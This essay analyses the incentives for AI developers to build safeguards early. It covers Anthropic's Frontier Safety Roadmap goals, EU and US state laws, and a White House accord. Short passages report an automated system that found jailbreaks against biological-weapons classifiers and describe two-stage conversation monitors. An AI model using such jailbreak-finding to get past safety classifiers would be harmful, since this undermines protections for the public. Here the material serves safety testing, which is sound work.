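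Regulators, rivals and a developer's own managers can change its incentives by making a safeguard more expensive to avoid or cheaper to build. They can also set a deadline that applies whether or not any model is near a threshold. A company can set such a deadline for itself, as Anthropic has publicly tried to do.

### Deadlines a company sets for itself

A forcing function works because everyone at a company knows its leaders have announced a goal. An employee who wants to do something that endangers the goal has to explain why, and colleagues can take the dispute to their managers. Karnofsky tried to apply his lesson about "ambitious but achievable" goals to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. For each proposed goal, staff asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought they could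 achieve it. They also asked what might make the company regret the promise, such as finding a better use for the same people.

In version 3.0, Anthropic described the goals as "not hard commitments" but public targets on which it would openly grade itself. It can change them, but says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because the company can't reach it. All full-time employees can read the complete Roadmap, while the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic keeps a dated log of every change, and its Risk Reports must discuss any goal it missed. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not how good the results were.

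Anthropic (2026) last revised the Roadmap on 19 October, and it moves old goals to an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). Together they give this picture:

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
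| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Marked as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly done |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
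| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security in many areas at once | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The automated search for jailbreaks is the clearest success, though in February Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would work. The company tested the system with eight questions against three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran both sides of the comparison, but it had specified the test eight months earlier, so it had little room to redefine success.

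Other goals were easier to reinterpret. One security project was to simulate, on a very small scale, how the company would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical protection. In May, Anthropic moved the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on everyday security. In October, it said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had given physical security little attention. The delay was probably sensible, and the project seems to have been useful. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had prototypes for measuring how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is early work on a kind of safeguard that had looked out of reach under the old policy, and the company has at least learned more about how long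 the rest would take.

Results were more mixed for the Constitution goal. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. It checked the sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. It also tried to break its arguments about alignment, though less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date. An outside reviewer might have judged the testing part of the goal missed, but the log doesn't describe any goal that way.

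A developer may continue work on a safeguard without a goal for it. In May, Anthropic decided against setting a new goal for data retention, saying that other internal processes would supply enough pressure. A month later, it launched Claude Fable 5 with a 30-day storage rule.

The Roadmap also had a deadline that Anthropic didn't control. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists several of these goals as the company's own response to AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The Roadmap called that level of automation plausible as soon as early 2027, and Anthropic expected to have met most of the goals by then. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It had finished the jailbreak and security projects, but the system for recording all critical development wasn't due for another seven weeks. It had also retired the Constitution goal three weeks earlier, though it continued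 its alignment assessments. The Roadmap therefore gave Anthropic a head start on some of the work. Under the old kind of promise, a developer would have had to wait until the rest was finished, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses a Roadmap goal.

Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic assesses its own work and decides what to redact. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the safety arguments that the new policy calls for, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Karnofsky replies that outsiders can compare the documents that companies publish, and that a good one puts pressure on rivals to do as well. That helps only if rivals publish something comparable.

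The complaint applies more to some goals than to others. It is fairly easy to tell whether a system found better jailbreaks than people did. It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic has achieved a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, its aim for July 2027. One of its newest goals is almost impossible to fail, because Anthropic can meet it by 15 January either by publishing a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development or by explaining why it decided not to.

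### What the law rewards

A law could penalize companies for avoiding preparation or order them to build safeguards. So far, lawmakers have mostly copied the frameworks that companies had already written. Karnofsky observed in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause.

The European Union's rules bear most directly on preparation. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer divides serious risks into tiers and describes the protections it would need at each one. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the developer must justify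 it. The developer may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

A forecast gives a developer some reason to prepare early. If a developer predicted that its models would reach a new capability tier in the spring and listed the protections they would need, it will struggle to explain then why it hasn't built them. It will also struggle to explain suddenly finding that its models are nowhere near the tier. But the developer defines the tiers itself, and a forecast doesn't oblige it to start building on any particular date.

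Fines could also push a developer to prepare. Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the company in the example took in $20 billion a year, the maximum would be $600 million. To raise its expected cost of avoidance from $100 million to the $168 million at which it would prepare, it would have to see a little over an 11 percent chance of being caught and fined the maximum. That isn't implausible, but an official would have to prove that the company had misjudged its own model, and even careful testers find the evidence ambiguous.

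California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses dangerous capabilities and applies protections in response. It also has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report serious dangers. The law doesn't set a threshold, prescribe a safeguard or require a pause.

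The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the sums in the example. Whistleblower protection probably matters more, because it makes customers, staff and investors more likely to find out about avoidance.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have favoured companies whose safeguards were ready, but the governor negotiated a version without it that is closer to California's law.

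A disclosure law can still encourage preparation indirectly, since a company that publishes an if-then commitment in its framework may be legally bound by it. The Midas Project relied on this when it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. But the same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. There may be good reasons for the separation, but it could leave the company's more ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't enforce.

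### The White House accord

The US government has preferred agreements with the companies to rules. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also set January dates for board reviews and minimum standards for internal controls. The standards are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

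None of the accord's dates depends on a capability threshold. A company has agreed to have the auditor and the controls whether or not its model is dangerous, so it gains nothing under the accord by denying the danger. This avoids the main weakness of an if-then commitment, at least for protections that every frontier developer should have.

Much depends on what the standards contain, and on the current timetable companies will hire their auditors about a month before the common standards exist. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules for them, but the question is fair because companies choose and pay their own auditors in this new profession. The accord also has no legal force, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open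 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. The EU Code also calls for planning and makes a release depend on the developer's own judgement of risk. Under the accord, companies have agreed to put some protections in place by fixed dates, but there is no penalty for missing them.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. Besides risk assessments and audits, he wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already started working with some, and its proposal on how governments could support them is due on 15 December. Embedded evaluators would deter avoidance more directly than a fine, because they could see in real time if a company interpreted its test results generously.

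Amodei also wants limits on how fast companies may develop AI, which would reduce what each one loses by waiting for a safeguard. Suppose the loss in the example fell from $100 million a month to $10 million. An honest declaration would then cost an unprepared developer $198 million instead of $1,008 million, making it much easier to afford. But developers would have less reason to prepare early. A developer certain to keep its promise would save only $15 million on average by preparing, down from $420 million. A speed limit would give companies more time to build safeguards, but lawmakers would probably still need to tell them to use the time that way.

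### Sharing the cost of a safeguard

If three companies split the $60 million cost of the safeguard, each would pay $20 million and would gain by preparing if avoidance cost it more than $88 million. The developer that did nothing in the example at the start of this section would now build the safeguard and, if the threshold arrived, declare it. Splitting the cost between two companies wouldn't be quite enough, because the break-even point would be $108 million.

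The simplest way to share safeguards is to publish their design. When Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 protections in October 2024, it said it hoped the description would be useful to organisations working on similar systems. Its later papers on classifiers explained how to train them and reduce their cost. Other companies can copy a method like this without repeating the failed experiments, but they still have to write their own lists of forbidden content, connect the classifiers to their products and handle complaints. Developers also can't publish everything. Anthropic redacts its Roadmap partly to keep attackers from learning about its current protections and partly to protect its intellectual property.

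Each company may wait for another to pay for the design work. If a rival's published design would reduce the build cost from $60 million to $20 million, a company that waits for it could save $40 million. But if its own model reaches the threshold before the design appears, it faces the full nine-month delay, which costs $900 million. A company that intends to keep its promise should wait only if it thinks the chance of that delay is below about 4 percent. Companies near the frontier can't be that confident, so the companies most likely to wait are those far behind and those that plan to deny reaching the threshold.

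Developers are more tempted to delay work on protection against state-backed thieves, because the company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit. A government that wants a powerful model can steal it from whichever developer has the weakest security, so one developer's excellent protection does little for the public if a rival's similar model is easy to steal.

Governments could pay for some of this work, and they could also reduce the security that companies need. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that developers protect their weights against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Parties bound by one wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. An agreement between two countries could therefore reduce the security that companies need, if each country could trust the other to keep it. The hard part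 would then be diplomacy rather than inventing protection against every state.

### Matching a rival's protections

Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards, when the cost is comparable, could also encourage early preparation. Williams and Freund think it supports a race to the top and want other companies to make the same promise.

The promise could reduce how much business a rival loses by going first. If OpenAI adds a filter that annoys some customers, they may switch to a competitor without one, but they have less reason to leave if that competitor has promised to follow. The promise would have more effect if several companies made it, but one would still have to go first, because companies that only promise to match one another can all keep their promises without adding any safeguards.

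The promise is also fairly loose. Anthropic doesn't commit to delaying a model while it catches up, and it admits that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether the promise applies. Rivals publish especially little about security, so Anthropic is much more likely to learn of a better classifier than of a better way to protect model weights.

### Do safeguards spread between companies?

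Written policies clearly spread between developers. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's first one, and the laws in Europe, California and New York built on them. It is less clear that the protections themselves spread. Anthropic's 2024 plan included a monitor in which a small model scanned conversations and passed suspicious ones to a stronger model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later described two-stage systems. The later companies may have learned from the earlier ones, but running a cheap check before an expensive one is an obvious way to save money, so they could easily have thought of it independently.

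Amodei believes that hiring spreads good practices. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible thing it does, and he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is hard to check, because he is describing his own company's influence and refers to the practice only as "X". Hiring could plausibly spread practices that candidates can see from outside, such as a published policy or a safety team with a good reputation. But few outsiders know a company's limits on outbound data, so a candidate is unlikely to turn down a job because of them.
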